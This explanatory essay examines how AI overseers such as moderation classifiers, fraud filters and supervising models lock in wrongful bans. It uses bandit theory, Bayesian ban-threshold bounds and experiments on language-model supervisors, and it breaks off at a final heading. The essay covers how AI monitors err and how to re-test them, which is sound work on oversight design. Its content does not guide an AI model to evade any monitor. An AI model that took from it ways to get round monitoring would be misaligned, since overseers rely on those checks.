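# Permanent exclusion errors: how AI overseers lock in early mistakes, and how to re-test what they have ruled out

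## How an overseer that stops testing keeps its mistakes

Platforms, banks and companies that run AI agents let automated systems make many decisions about what to allow. A moderation classifier bans accounts, a fraud filter declines payments, and a supervising model halts another model's actions or stops sending it work. These systems make mistakes both when they approve and when they block. Later events can expose a mistaken approval, but a block usually leaves nothing further to observe, so a mistaken one can stand for as long as the system runs. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s under the name *incomplete learning*, mostly in sellers who set prices.

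Suppose a platform bans any account that its classifier flags twice. Two people open accounts. One is a harmless bicycle seller, but two of her early posts resemble spam, so the classifier flags them and the platform bans her. The other is a swindler whose early posts look ordinary, so the platform lets him stay. When he later sends fraudulent payment links, customers complain and a moderator closes his account. The platform has now corrected its mistake about the swindler, but it hasn't corrected its mistake about the bicycle seller, because a banned account cannot post the ordinary messages that would have outweighed the two flags.

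The classifier is an *overseer*, meaning a person, model or automated system that decides what to allow. An *option* is anything the overseer can allow or exclude, such as a user, behaviour, transaction or another agent. The ban on the bicycle seller is a *wrongful exclusion* because she is in fact safe. If the platform never corrects the ban because it gathers no further evidence on her, the ban is also a *permanent exclusion error*. A *re-test* is any deliberate step that gathers new evidence on an excluded option, such as letting her post with restrictions for a month. Re-tests can also lead to mistakes. If the platform gave the swindler a second chance in July and took three weeks without trouble as proof of reform, it would commit a *false clearance*, the readmission of an option that is in fact unsafe.

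The two accounts ended differently because of *one-sided feedback*, which means the overseer sees outcomes only for the options it allowed. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, find the same problem in card fraud, spam filtering and decisions to release prisoners, and they show that a steady supply of new data may not fix it. In their example, one type of applicant makes up a tenth of the stream and has no features in common with the rest. The type deserves approval by a small margin, but noise in the first few samples puts the estimate just below the cutoff. From then on, the model wrongly rejects every applicant of that type. It gets no more outcomes for them, and data from the other nine tenths can't correct the estimate.

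The asymmetry does depend on harm being visible. An approved account that quietly copies other people's data may go unnoticed for years.

### The bandit problem and the greedy rule

A *bandit problem* is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser learns only by choosing them. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where each pull of a lever gives the player a payoff and some information about that machine. *Exploration* means choosing an option partly to learn about it, giving up some immediate payoff. A chooser who follows the *greedy rule* never explores and always takes the option that looks best on present evidence.

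Take an overseer that must hand each task to one of two agents. Agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks and agent B on 50%, but the overseer knows neither figure. It tries each agent once and follows the greedy rule after that. One possible run, with invented results, goes like this:

| Task | Agent chosen | Result | A's record | B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | failure | 0 of 1 | none |
| 2 | B | success | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
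| 3 | B | failure | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | B | failure | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | B | success | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 50 | B | success | 0 of 1 | 25 of 49 |

A's average is zero. B's average can fall but never reach zero, because it includes a success, so the overseer never goes back to A, the better agent. One run in five starts with these two results (0.4 × 0.5). *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the trivial case and proves that the greedy rule also fails, with some probability, after many initial trials of each option. A single re-test of A would have had a 0.6 chance of reopening the question by raising A's record to one success in two, about level with B's.

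The bicycle seller is less likely than agent A to get a second chance. An overseer that drops A keeps measuring B, and in a less extreme run B might do badly enough that the overseer goes back to A. Excluding an account brings no spam and no complaints, month after month, so the overseer never sees a bad result that would prompt it to let the seller back in.

Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier results in which the greedy rule works well because the cases that arrive are varied and share enough structure for evidence about one to apply to another. If honest bicycle sellers elsewhere on the platform keep posting messages like hers, the classifier may learn that such messages are harmless. Jiang and colleagues also cite work on email spam in which a simple greedy filter did better than one that let some rejected messages through at random. The risk of lasting errors is greatest when the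 excluded option is unlike anything the overseer still allows, or when the ban applies to one individual and no change in the classifier will lift it.

### What evidence survives exclusion

Exclusion seldom destroys all evidence. What remains depends on what the overseer has shut out.

Banned users can appeal, complain in public and ask friends to complain for them. An appeal helps to the extent that it adds something the original decision lacked, and many add little. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's system deletes Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal is often through more AI. A second model that rereads the flagged post may catch a plain misreading, but it still has no evidence of how the user would have behaved if the account had stayed open. Appeals also come only from people who think they are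 worth the trouble.

If an overseer stops an AI agent partway through a task, engineers can sometimes use the logs to replay the run without the interruption and see how it would have ended. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this kind of counterfactual replay to score AI models as supervisors of other agents. Of 87 runs, 25 would have succeeded without intervention, and the supervisor GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of those 25. The other supervisors raised few false alarms, and even Luna's did little damage in that environment. Replay needs a setting that engineers can restore, such as a software sandbox. It cannot show how a customer would have replied to a message that the overseer blocked. If training has removed a behaviour from a model altogether, there are also no new logs of it to replay.

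When an overseer excludes another agent, the remaining evidence about that agent comes mainly from third parties that still deal with it. A shared blocklist cuts off that source too, since every overseer that adopts the list stops producing reports for the rest. An agent that relies on its own experience has even less evidence. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a setup very close to the table above. A language model handed arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each of 50 rounds, it saw the full tally for both. Over 30 runs each, an older small model (Qwen2.5-7B), GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to pick one peer within the first few rounds and stick with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard exploration algorithm on the same task mostly settled on the better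 peer while still trying the other occasionally.

Distrust is not always permanent. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put models into a survival game with a teammate they could not drop, where checking a teammate's answer to a puzzle cost a coin. With a teammate who never erred, Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game, against 4.9 when it had no memory of earlier games. When the teammate failed once, in the first game, and then played reliably for ten more, Opus averaged 2.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as often as it would with a stranger. Recovery was slow and partial, but it was possible because a distrustful agent in Chen's game checks more and so learns more. In the delegation experiment, a distrustful agent delegated to others instead. The designer of an overseer can choose whether distrust makes it check an agent more or avoid that agent.

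### Three causes of a lasting error

A wrongful exclusion can persist because no new evidence arrives, because evidence arrives but nothing acts on it, or because the option has changed since the overseer excluded it. The bicycle seller's ban persists because no new evidence arrives, and the remedy is to re-test the seller.

In 2026, some bans on the chat platform Discord stayed in place despite evidence that the users had done nothing wrong. Discord's systems compare uploaded images with known harmful material, and they sometimes flag innocent pictures such as chessboards or game inventories. According to the company's statement, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), the software should have paused uploads while staff reviewed the image, but a bug banned the account instead. The same bug kept the ban from lifting after staff had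 cleared the user, "so it just stayed in place". The bug banned around 8,200 accounts between May and early July, and some 200 more over one weekend, before many public complaints led Discord to reinstate people. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) notes that a reader-written correction attached to Discord's post disputed that everyone had been reinstated.

Re-testing would not have helped those users, because Discord's staff already had the right answer. The fix was to connect the reviewer's verdict to the ban. However, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), the flagged images bypassed human review. If that were right, part of the failure would be a lack of new evidence. Discord's own account, which is more detailed and closer to the source, describes a review that took place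 but had no effect.

An exclusion that was correct when it was made can become a mistake if the option changes. For example, a company bars an outside agent for leaking customer records, and the agent's developer later replaces the model inside it. Or a platform bans a hijacked account, and the owner then recovers it. More careful testing at the start would not have helped in either case. The overseer needs an expiry date on the exclusion or some notice that the option has changed.

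A stuck learner does not always recover when the quantity it is estimating changes. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies a decision maker who repeatedly estimates an unknown quantity and acts as though the estimate were exact. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the decision maker can get stuck even if the quantity fluctuates in ordinary ways, but that a sustained drift away from the sticking point prevents this if it is fast enough. However, their decision maker keeps observing responses, while an overseer that has banned an account observes none and so can miss even a large change. They also show that estimating from a limited window of recent observations can free the learner without forced experiments. The nearest equivalent for an overseer is to let old flags lapse, which works only if the lapse reopens the account.

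Incomplete learning, in the strict sense, is a positive chance that the learner never finds out the truth, however long it continues. Of these causes, only the lack of new evidence fits that definition. Discord's staff had found out the truth, and so had the company that barred the leaking agent, although what the company had learned later went out of date.

### From a seller's price to the hot stove

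In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins saw that a chooser who always takes the option with the best average can get stuck on an inferior one. As Keskin and Zeevi recount, he proposed forced experiments on a schedule fixed in advance. The economist Michael Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) considers a seller who can choose among a few prices but does not know how demand responds to them. Even with the best possible plan, which weighs the cost of each experiment against the later profit from better knowledge, the seller may still settle on the wrong price for good. Later profits count for less than present ones, so at some point another experiment costs more than it is expected to bring in, and a seller misled by early sales stops experimenting before finding the mistake.

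Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the analysis to a much wider class of problems and confirmed that incomplete learning is sometimes optimal. An overseer that makes some permanent exclusion errors is therefore not necessarily badly built, because the losses from finding every error could outweigh the benefits.

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives a numerical example of how learning can stop. A seller knows that the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*, but doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give one half. A seller who charges 1 will see half the customers buy whichever formula is true, so no number of sales will tell the two apart. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so staying at 1 loses roughly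 8% of revenue in every period if the first is true and 6% if the second is. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who always charges what currently looks best can drift to such an uninformative price and remain there. A ban is the extreme case of an uninformative price, because the overseer sees no further activity from the account whether it was safe or not.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, extended the idea from sellers to people and organisations. They called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on a cold one again. The effect is a bias towards underestimating options, which arises because learners sample an option less after it disappoints them. It affects any option that looks worse at first than it really is, especially if the option is novel or variable. Denrell and March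 found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the bias but also makes learners stick longer with options that really are poor. For the same reason, an overseer that forgives faster will make more false clearances.

A learner can become biased against an option without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner who samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average was good but only once more if it was bad. The option's true value is zero, yet about 59% of such learners end with a negative average. An overseer that throttles suspicious accounts instead of banning them is in this position. Its error shrinks as observations accumulate, even if slowly, whereas a ban stops the observations that would correct the error.

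### How much of this work is about AI oversight

There is little direct evidence of how often AI overseers keep their mistakes, and none of the sources cited here follows an overseer's exclusions over months to count how many were wrong and stayed wrong. The theory comes from pricing and the study of organisations, and the work on one-sided feedback draws its cases from lending, hiring and fraud. Experiments on language models in bandit tasks are more closely related. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models explore too little and skip the occasional re-checks that would guard against false certainty, but those models were choosing among payoffs and had no rules to enforce. *ReplayRCA* tests AI supervisors, though only one run at a time and with no standing bans. The Meta and Discord cases involve real bans, but the evidence for them comes from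 press reports and a company's own statements.

The same mechanism should apply wherever excluding an option cuts off information about its outcomes. An engineer can check this for a given system by looking at what data still arrives about an option after a ban. The pricing example is a weaker guide to how much harm a mistake does and how reliable a re-test is. A seller with the wrong price loses a few per cent of revenue, and customers don't disguise their demand during an experiment, whereas a banned swindler has a strong incentive to behave well while the platform is re-testing him.

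## Estimating how many safe options will be shut out for good

A designer can estimate the rate of permanent exclusion errors before building anything. The simplest estimate needs only the initial probability that an option is safe and how far that probability must fall before the overseer bans the option for good.

### A limit on wrongful bans

Assume every option is either safe or unsafe. The overseer starts with a probability p₀ that a given option is safe and updates it correctly as evidence arrives. It bans the option for good once the probability falls to a threshold p∗.

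Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform's classifier checks posts one at a time, flagging a quarter of the posts from safe accounts and three quarters of those from unsafe accounts. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence so far if the account is unsafe, divided by its probability if the account is safe. The ratio starts at 1, and each flag multiplies it by 3, while each clean check divides it by 3. If 90% of accounts are safe, the odds that an account is unsafe start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by the ratio gives the current odds. The classifier flagged the bicycle seller's first two posts, so her ratio is 9 and the odds that her account is unsafe are now even. With p∗ = 0.5, the platform bans her.

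How often this happens depends on how the ratio moves for safe accounts. For a safe account, the next check triples the ratio with probability ¼ and cuts it to a third with probability ¾. On average the ratio stays the same, since ¼ × 3 + ¾ × ⅓ = 1. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. For safe options, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is a martingale whatever form the evidence takes. Each outcome multiplies the ratio by the outcome's probability for an unsafe option divided by its probability for a safe one. Averaging over outcomes for a safe option means multiplying each of these factors by the outcome's probability for a safe option and adding the results. The safe probabilities cancel and leave the probabilities for an unsafe option, which add up to 1.

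Now suppose the platform stops checking an account once its ratio reaches 9. The average ratio across safe accounts is still 1, and no ratio can fall below zero. If more than one safe account in nine reached 9, those accounts alone would push the average above 1. The same reasoning works for any level. A ban at threshold p∗ requires a ratio of [(1 − p∗) / p∗] × [p₀ / (1 − p₀)], so:

chance of banning a safe option ≤ [p∗ / (1 − p∗)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

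With p₀ = 0.9 and p∗ = 0.5, the limit is about 11%. Out of 1,000 accounts, 900 are safe, and the platform bans 100 of them along with all 100 unsafe ones, so half of all bans are wrongful. Lowering p∗ to 0.2 cuts the limit to about 2.8%. The platform then bans 25 safe accounts and 100 unsafe ones, so one ban in five is wrongful.

| Starting probability of "safe" (p₀) | Ban threshold (p∗) | Safe options banned, at most | Share of bans that are wrongful |
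|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 44% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.0% | 50% |

If the overseer updates correctly, the share of its bans that are wrong equals the threshold p∗, because it bans an option when its probability that the option is safe falls to p∗. A platform with very few unsafe accounts bans a smaller fraction of its safe users than one with many, but each of its bans is just as likely to be wrong.

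A second method gives the same numbers. Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, note that a belief updated by Bayes' rule is itself a martingale, and that with two possible truths this can be enough to calculate how often learning ends at each end point. Here the probability of "safe" starts at 0.9 and ends at either 1 or the threshold of 0.5. Its average must stay at 0.9, so a fifth of all accounts must end at 0.5. Half of that fifth, or 100 accounts in 1,000, are safe.

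*Further Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem* (Keener, 1985) shows that a fixed threshold is the best plan in a bandit problem with two possible states of the world. The learner chooses one option whenever the probability of a given state is above a constant and the other whenever it is below. That probability can cross back over the threshold as the learner gathers evidence, but a ban prevents this when it stops new evidence from coming in.

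In the flag example, a lower threshold means the platform bans fewer safe users but takes longer to ban unsafe ones. An unsafe account gets through four checks on average before a ban at p∗ = 0.5, and eight at p∗ = 0.2.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

The formula gives the actual ban rate, not just a limit on it, when there are only two types of option, evidence keeps arriving for as long as an option remains allowed, and the probability lands exactly on the threshold when it reaches it. The flag example meets all three conditions at p∗ = 0.5, so exactly one safe account in nine is eventually banned. More than half of those drew flags on both of their first two checks, as the bicycle seller's account did.

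If the evidence comes in large steps, the probability can jump past the threshold. At p∗ = 0.2 the ratio must reach 36, but it moves in powers of 3, so it goes from 27 to 81. The platform then bans only one safe account in 81, or 1.2%, and a tenth of its bans are wrongful. If the evidence runs out early, perhaps because many accounts post only a few times, the platform again bans fewer safe accounts than the formula allows, but it also misses more unsafe ones.

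The overseer has only two hypotheses about users, so a safe user who fits neither can drift towards a ban indefinitely. For example, a safe user's ordinary messages may look odd to the classifier, perhaps because she writes in a second language. If the classifier flags 40% of her posts instead of 25%, her chance of an eventual ban is 44%. At 50%, she is certain to be banned if she keeps posting. An average error rate of 11% may therefore hide a small group of safe users, almost all of whom the platform bans.

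Double counting does similar damage. The bicycle seller's two posts might contain the same phrase about "quick payment", so a flag on one guarantees a flag on the other. An overseer that treats the flags as independent multiplies the odds by 9 when it should multiply them by 3. The chance that a safe account is shut out after two checks rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4.

A wrong value of p₀ changes the share of bans that are wrongful. Suppose the platform uses p₀ = 0.9, but 99% of accounts are safe. Each safe account still faces an 11% risk of being banned, because that risk depends on the value the platform uses. But 1,000 accounts now include 990 safe ones and only 10 unsafe ones. The platform bans 110 of the safe accounts, so about 92% of its bans are wrongful. A designer will underestimate p₀ in this way if they estimate it from accounts that users have reported, because unsafe accounts are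 concentrated there.

The strongest assumption is that the overseer updates its beliefs correctly. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study a learner that has two candidate models of the world, possibly both wrong, and uses Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. In some cases the learner's beliefs settle on one model, but in others they keep fluctuating however much data arrives. That would be a problem for an overseer with a permanent ban threshold, because fluctuating beliefs are likely to reach the threshold eventually if it lies within their range.

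The formula works best as a first check on a proposed design. If it gives an unacceptable figure under favourable assumptions, the designer can reject the threshold at once. If the figure looks acceptable, the designer still has to find out whether real flags are independent and whether some safe users are flagged far more often than others.

### The greedy rule after several trials

An overseer that assigns tasks compares agents with one another instead of with a fixed threshold. Under the greedy rule, it can still drop the better agent for good. Suppose agent A, which succeeds on 60% of tasks, and agent B, which succeeds on 50%, each get two trials first. If A fails both and B succeeds at least once, A gets no more work, as in the earlier run with one trial each. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.12. The total chance of dropping A for good is at least this high, since A can also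 start with a mixed record and lose its place later.

Increasing the trials of each agent from two to ten only reduces the chance that the overseer never returns to A from 12% to roughly 10%. The chance that A fails all ten trials is about one in ten thousand, but the overseer can also drop A after some successes. For example, if A succeeds on only four of its first ten tasks and B's average stays above 40% from then on, the overseer never returns to A. Adding up all the cases of this kind gives the 10%.

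Banihashem and colleagues prove that if the two options are close in quality, the chance that the greedy rule never returns to the better one is at least a constant times 1/√N, where N is the number of initial trials of each option. Quadrupling the trials therefore only halves this minimum. The minimum starts to shrink quickly once N is large compared with 1 divided by the square of the gap between the options' success rates. For success rates of 60% and 50%, that takes hundreds of trials of each option.

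The proof combines two events that together keep the better option out. The better option has a run of bad luck in its first trials, and the worse option's average never drops below a level slightly under its true value. A martingale argument shows that the second event has a real chance of happening. Because the two options' results are independent, the chance of both events is the product of their probabilities.

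Banihashem and colleagues consider choosers who mark every option down for uncertainty, as an overseer might if it assumed the worst about agents it knew little about. These choosers have essentially the same guaranteed failure rate as the plain greedy rule. Marking options up for uncertainty does help, because little-tried options then get more trials. A moderate, fixed markup still leaves some chance of failure, and to remove it the markup must grow with the number of decisions.

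When a group of decision makers shares its records, a small fraction of optimists is enough to reduce losses sharply, because their trials produce evidence that the others lack. This suggests that in a company with twenty overseers working from one log, one overseer could do most of the exploring, but only if the others read the log and act on it.

Some options never get a first trial. Suppose an overseer expects an established agent to succeed on 70% of tasks and a new one on 60%, and suppose these expectations are right on average across agents of each kind. Banihashem and colleagues prove that a greedy overseer then has a probability of at least 0.1, the difference between the two expectations, of never trying the new agent. The reasoning resembles that for the ban limit. The expected difference between the agents is a martingale that starts at 0.1, so its average stays at 0.1. If the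 new agent ever gets a task, the difference must have fallen to zero or below by then. Because the difference can never exceed 1, the average can stay at 0.1 only if the new agent goes untried in at least a tenth of cases. In some of those cases, though not all, the new agent is the better one.

Having more options can make failure more likely. When one option is good and many others are nearly as good, a lucky run by any of the others can draw the overseer away from the best one, so the minimum chance of failure rises with the number of near-equals, up to a limit.

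These results concern choosers who make one decision each and have no reason to learn for later. An overseer that works through a whole session has some reason to experiment, since it can use what it learns before the session ends. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines whether this small amount of exploration adds up to enough. In its model, each agent makes a fixed number of decisions in a row, sees everything that earlier agents recorded, and plans as well as possible for its own session. The problem vanishes in the easy case where payoffs involve no luck and an agent cares only about the better of its two results, because the first agent tries both options and everyone then knows which is best.

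The failure returns when payoffs are random. For any fixed session length, as long as trying an option carries a small penalty, there is a positive chance that the agents try the better option only a few times and then abandon it. The resulting loss grows in proportion to time. This holds whether an agent cares about the total, the best or the worst of its results. After a few early failures, the better option's record can be so poor that even a full session of successes would not lift it above its rival, so no agent planning for one session has a reason to try it. However, the guaranteed chance of failure gets smaller as sessions get longer.

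Many AI overseers plausibly work this way. A model may start each session afresh, with a saved record of past decisions, and its developers may score it on that session alone. A human review team with quarterly targets is in much the same position. In either case, someone outside the session has to order the re-tests.

### Why a patient learner can still stop on the wrong option

Making the overseer care about the long run doesn't fully prevent permanent exclusion errors, as Rothschild's result about sellers already shows. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, give the standard form of the result. If trying one option reveals nothing about the others, and the learner discounts future rewards at all, the best plan always has a positive probability of ending on an inferior option. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*,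 established this for a general class of such problems.

A *discount factor* sets how much future rewards count. At 0.99 per day, a success tomorrow counts for 99% of a success today, and a success in a hundred days counts for about 37%. Suppose an overseer with this discount factor has one task a day to assign. It knows that agent B succeeds half the time. Agent A is either good and succeeds 60% of the time, or poor and succeeds 30% of the time. The overseer starts out considering A equally likely to be good or poor.

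Now let A be good but fail its first seven tasks, which happens about once in 600 cases. The probability that A is good has then dropped to just under 2%. Giving A an eighth task would reduce that day's expected successes by about 0.194. Suppose that task could show for certain whether A is good. If A proved good, the overseer would gain a tenth of a success on every later day, or 9.9 successes in total after discounting. At a probability just under 2%, the expected gain is about 0.193. This is slightly less than the loss, even with a perfect test, so an overseer following the best plan drops A by this point. B's results provide no evidence about A, so A stays excluded permanently.

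A discount factor of 0.999 postpones that point to the twelfth straight failure, which a good agent reaches about once in 60,000 cases. The true error rates are higher because real tests are imperfect and other unlucky sequences also cause errors. Like a lower ban threshold, greater patience makes lasting errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

A learner judged only by its average result over an unlimited future could eliminate permanent exclusion errors. Francetich and Kreps describe a simple way to do this, which is to try everything on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and follow the greedy rule on all other days. The tests never stop, so the learner finds the truth with probability one, but they become so rare (only ten in the first thousand days) that they don't lower the long-run average. Such methods may be a poor choice for a learner that discounts the future. In simulations by Francetich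 and Kreps, methods with excellent long-run records, including Thompson sampling, could do worse than methods that took account of the short-run losses from learning.

So far the learner has had a few separate options to choose from, and the loss from each trial couldn't be made arbitrarily small. When the learner chooses from a continuous range, as a seller does with a price, it can make an experiment and the resulting loss as small as it likes, but learning can still stop. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, describe *learning traps*, in which a learner's choices become less and less informative until its belief settles short of the truth. Such a learner gets stuck on choices like the price in Harrison and colleagues' example, at which two demand formulas predict the same sales.

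The learner is drawn toward the trap because its choices carry little information when its belief is close, so its next step is small. Suppose each step either halves the distance to the trap or increases it by half, with equal chances. The average distance doesn't change, but one step of each kind, in either order, leaves the learner at three quarters of its original distance. After many steps it is almost certainly very close. Loertscher and McLennan prove that such traps still exist when the learner values future rewards only slightly. They also note that a very patient learner will generally avoid nearly uninformative choices. This left open whether enough patience would let a learner escape.

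### Learning when the choice is a matter of degree

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, show that in one standard model no finite amount of patience is enough. In each period a decision maker picks an action *x* from a range and observes an outcome equal to α + β*x* plus random noise. It knows this formula is right but doesn't know the baseline α or the action's effect β. It updates its beliefs correctly and accounts for the value of information when it chooses.

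To separate α from β, the decision maker has to vary *x*. The information an action provides about β grows with the square of its distance from the average of past actions, so an action close to that average reveals almost nothing about β. But a decision maker trying to do well tends to settle on one action.

A firm's advertising shows how a wrong belief can fit the evidence. Suppose a campaign of size *x* costs *x*²/2 and produces sales of 1 + *x* plus noise. The best choice is *x* = 1, which yields an average profit of 1.5. But suppose the firm believes that baseline sales are 1.25 and the effect of advertising is 0.5. It then chooses *x* = 0.5 and expects sales of 1.5, which is also what sales actually average at that size. The firm sees no sign of its error and goes on earning an average of 1.375, about 8% less than it could.

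A forward-looking firm has a reason to try other campaigns, but the reason weakens as the firm grows confident. For a small departure from what looks like the best campaign, both the cost and the value of the information gained are proportional to the square of the departure's size. Kaji and colleagues prove that when the firm is confident, further experiments are worth too little to keep the campaigns varying as much as learning requires. The firm keeps making small changes, but each one revises its belief only slightly, which leads to a smaller change, and the total information the firm ever gathers about β stays finite.

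Two results follow for every discount factor below one. The probability that a decision maker stays near a wrong belief of this kind can be made as close to one as desired by making it confident enough in that belief at the start. Under mild conditions, for almost every true value of α and β, its estimate of β converges to a wrong value with probability one. A decision maker that understood its own plan would know from the start that it would never learn the exact value. A plan can both learn the truth and be optimal only in the limit as the discount factor approaches one.

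The second result is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts even a tiny error in the final estimate as wrong. The simulations do show large errors. With a true effect of 1, the median estimate after 1,000 periods was 0.53 from one starting belief and 1.36 from another. But Kaji and colleagues chose starting beliefs that were already confident and mistaken, and used a discount factor of only 0.6. Their simulations therefore show that large errors can persist, but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

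The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026), proves similar results for decision makers that do not plan ahead, including automated systems and AI agents that pursue a per-period objective. The results hold if the action responds smoothly to beliefs and changes when the estimated effect changes, even if the predicted outcome at the current action stays the same. Two decision makers with the same starting belief can end up with opposite errors because of chance differences in the outcomes they saw. Rules that keep the predicted outcome at a fixed target are an exception, and full learning can be likely under them.

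The learner in these papers sees an outcome in every period, whatever it does, and never bans anything. The closest match in oversight is a control with many settings, such as a daily posting limit for suspicious accounts. A platform that holds the limit near ten posts can't tell whether complaints about these accounts come from a fixed dislike of them or rise with each post they make. If it wrongly concludes that every post does harm, it may keep the limit low for years while the complaints match its forecasts exactly. Two copies of the same overseer could also settle on different limits for the same kind of account.

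Reopening a banned account is a large step with a definite cost, so the argument about ever smaller experiments does not apply to bans, and Rothschild's result is the better guide. The result that learning fails with probability one does not apply either. The warning about patience still holds, so a designer can't assume that an overseer with a long-term objective will gather enough evidence without further instruction.

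Kaji and colleagues limit their conclusions to a stable environment in which nobody behaves strategically and all relevant evidence comes from the decision maker's own actions. They say that outside data, mandatory experiments or natural variation could change the outcome. Overseers often have some outside data, such as appeals and reports from other platforms, which should make lasting errors less likely than in the model. The effect of strategic behaviour is harder to predict. A swindler who behaves well during re-tests makes the evidence less reliable, so even an overseer that experiments a lot may learn little.

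### Optimal for whom

Even if the best possible plan makes some lasting errors, a particular overseer's errors may be avoidable. A greedy system also makes lasting errors, usually more than it should, so the existence of an error doesn't show which sort of system produced it. A designer has to compare the error rate with the cost of further tests, and none of these theorems provides the figures for that.

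"Optimal" also refers only to the costs and benefits the designer has entered. Suppose a platform earns 1 unit from each safe account it keeps and loses 4 from each unsafe one. If it ignores the value of learning, it should ban an account once the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, which happens below p∗ = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. With p₀ = 0.9, it could then ban up to 44% of safe accounts. But suppose a safe user who sells bicycles for a living loses 15 units herself if her account is banned. If the platform counts her loss as well as its own, the threshold falls to 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 and the limit on wrongful bans falls to 2.8%, even though the classifier and the evidence are the same.

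The discount factor raises the same issue. A platform that replaces its systems every two years may have little use for evidence that only becomes useful in the third, while the banned seller may want to trade for another twenty. When several overseers share records, a re-test by one informs all the others, but the one that runs it carries the whole burden. Each may therefore serve its own interests best by leaving the re-test to another, and a safe agent can then remain shut out everywhere.

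## Checking whether the overseer gives up too early

The estimates so far depend on knowing the overseer's stopping rule. Human reviewers rarely have a written rule for how many chances an account gets, and a language model that decides case by case doesn't have one either. An evaluator therefore has to infer when the overseer tends to give up, either from its existing records or from its choices in a controlled test.

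### What the habit looks like in the records

The learner in Denrell's earlier example takes ten more samples of an option if the first two look good, but only one more if they look bad. If the option's true value is zero and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the final estimates of many such learners average −0.141.

Each learner handles its data correctly, taking a plain average of everything it has seen. The bias arises because later samples dilute a good first impression more than a bad one. A learner whose first two samples average +1 takes ten more, which average zero in expectation, so its expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. A learner whose first two samples average −1 takes only one more, so its expected final average is −2/3.

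Averaged over all possible first results, the lucky half of learners end at about +0.09 and the unlucky half at about −0.38. The unlucky half's error is four times as large because they have three samples instead of twelve. An evaluator can look for the same pattern in an overseer's decisions: the options it dropped should have shorter histories than those it kept, and if someone collects fresh outcomes for both, the dropped options should improve by more than the kept ones decline. Any noisy ranking shows some movement towards the middle, but in this example it would be equally large in both directions if every option had the same number of samples.

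The bias grows with the noise. If single outcomes have a standard deviation of 5, the final average falls to −0.705. Denrell also proves that, for any distribution of outcomes, the final average is too low whenever a better first impression always leads to more samples afterward. The same holds for a learner that gives recent outcomes extra weight. If the learner instead takes more samples after a bad first impression, it overrates the option. The distrustful models in Chen's survival game sampled this way, checking a teammate more often after a failure. So it's worth finding out early whether the overseer collects more or less evidence about an option after a bad outcome.

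A learner that updates by Bayes' rule allows for the size of its sample, and one might expect that to remove the problem. It removes only part of it. Take 100 new agents, half of them good, and a first test that good agents pass 60% of the time and poor agents 40%. Fifty agents pass, of whom 30 are good. The overseer keeps working with these and eventually learns the truth about each. The other fifty fail, and the overseer drops them, correctly believing that each has a 40% chance of being good. Its average belief is still 50%, which is exactly right:

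| Agents | Number | Final belief that the agent is good |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, turned out good | 30 | 100% |
| Passed, turned out poor | 20 | 0% |
| Failed and dropped | 50 | 40% |

But 70 of the 100 agents now have a rating below 50%, although only 50 are poor, and the dropped agents include 20 good ones. Denrell proves the general result that, when values and outcomes are normally distributed, Bayesian learners' estimates are right on average, but most end up below the average they started from. In his simulations, 53.4% did so when outcomes were fairly steady and 57.7% when they were noisier.

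For this reason, a calibration check, which compares stated probabilities with actual frequencies, won't reveal the habit. The overseer in the example would pass, because 40% of the agents it rates at 40% are good. The evaluator has to check how much evidence the low ratings are based on.

### Avoidance in people

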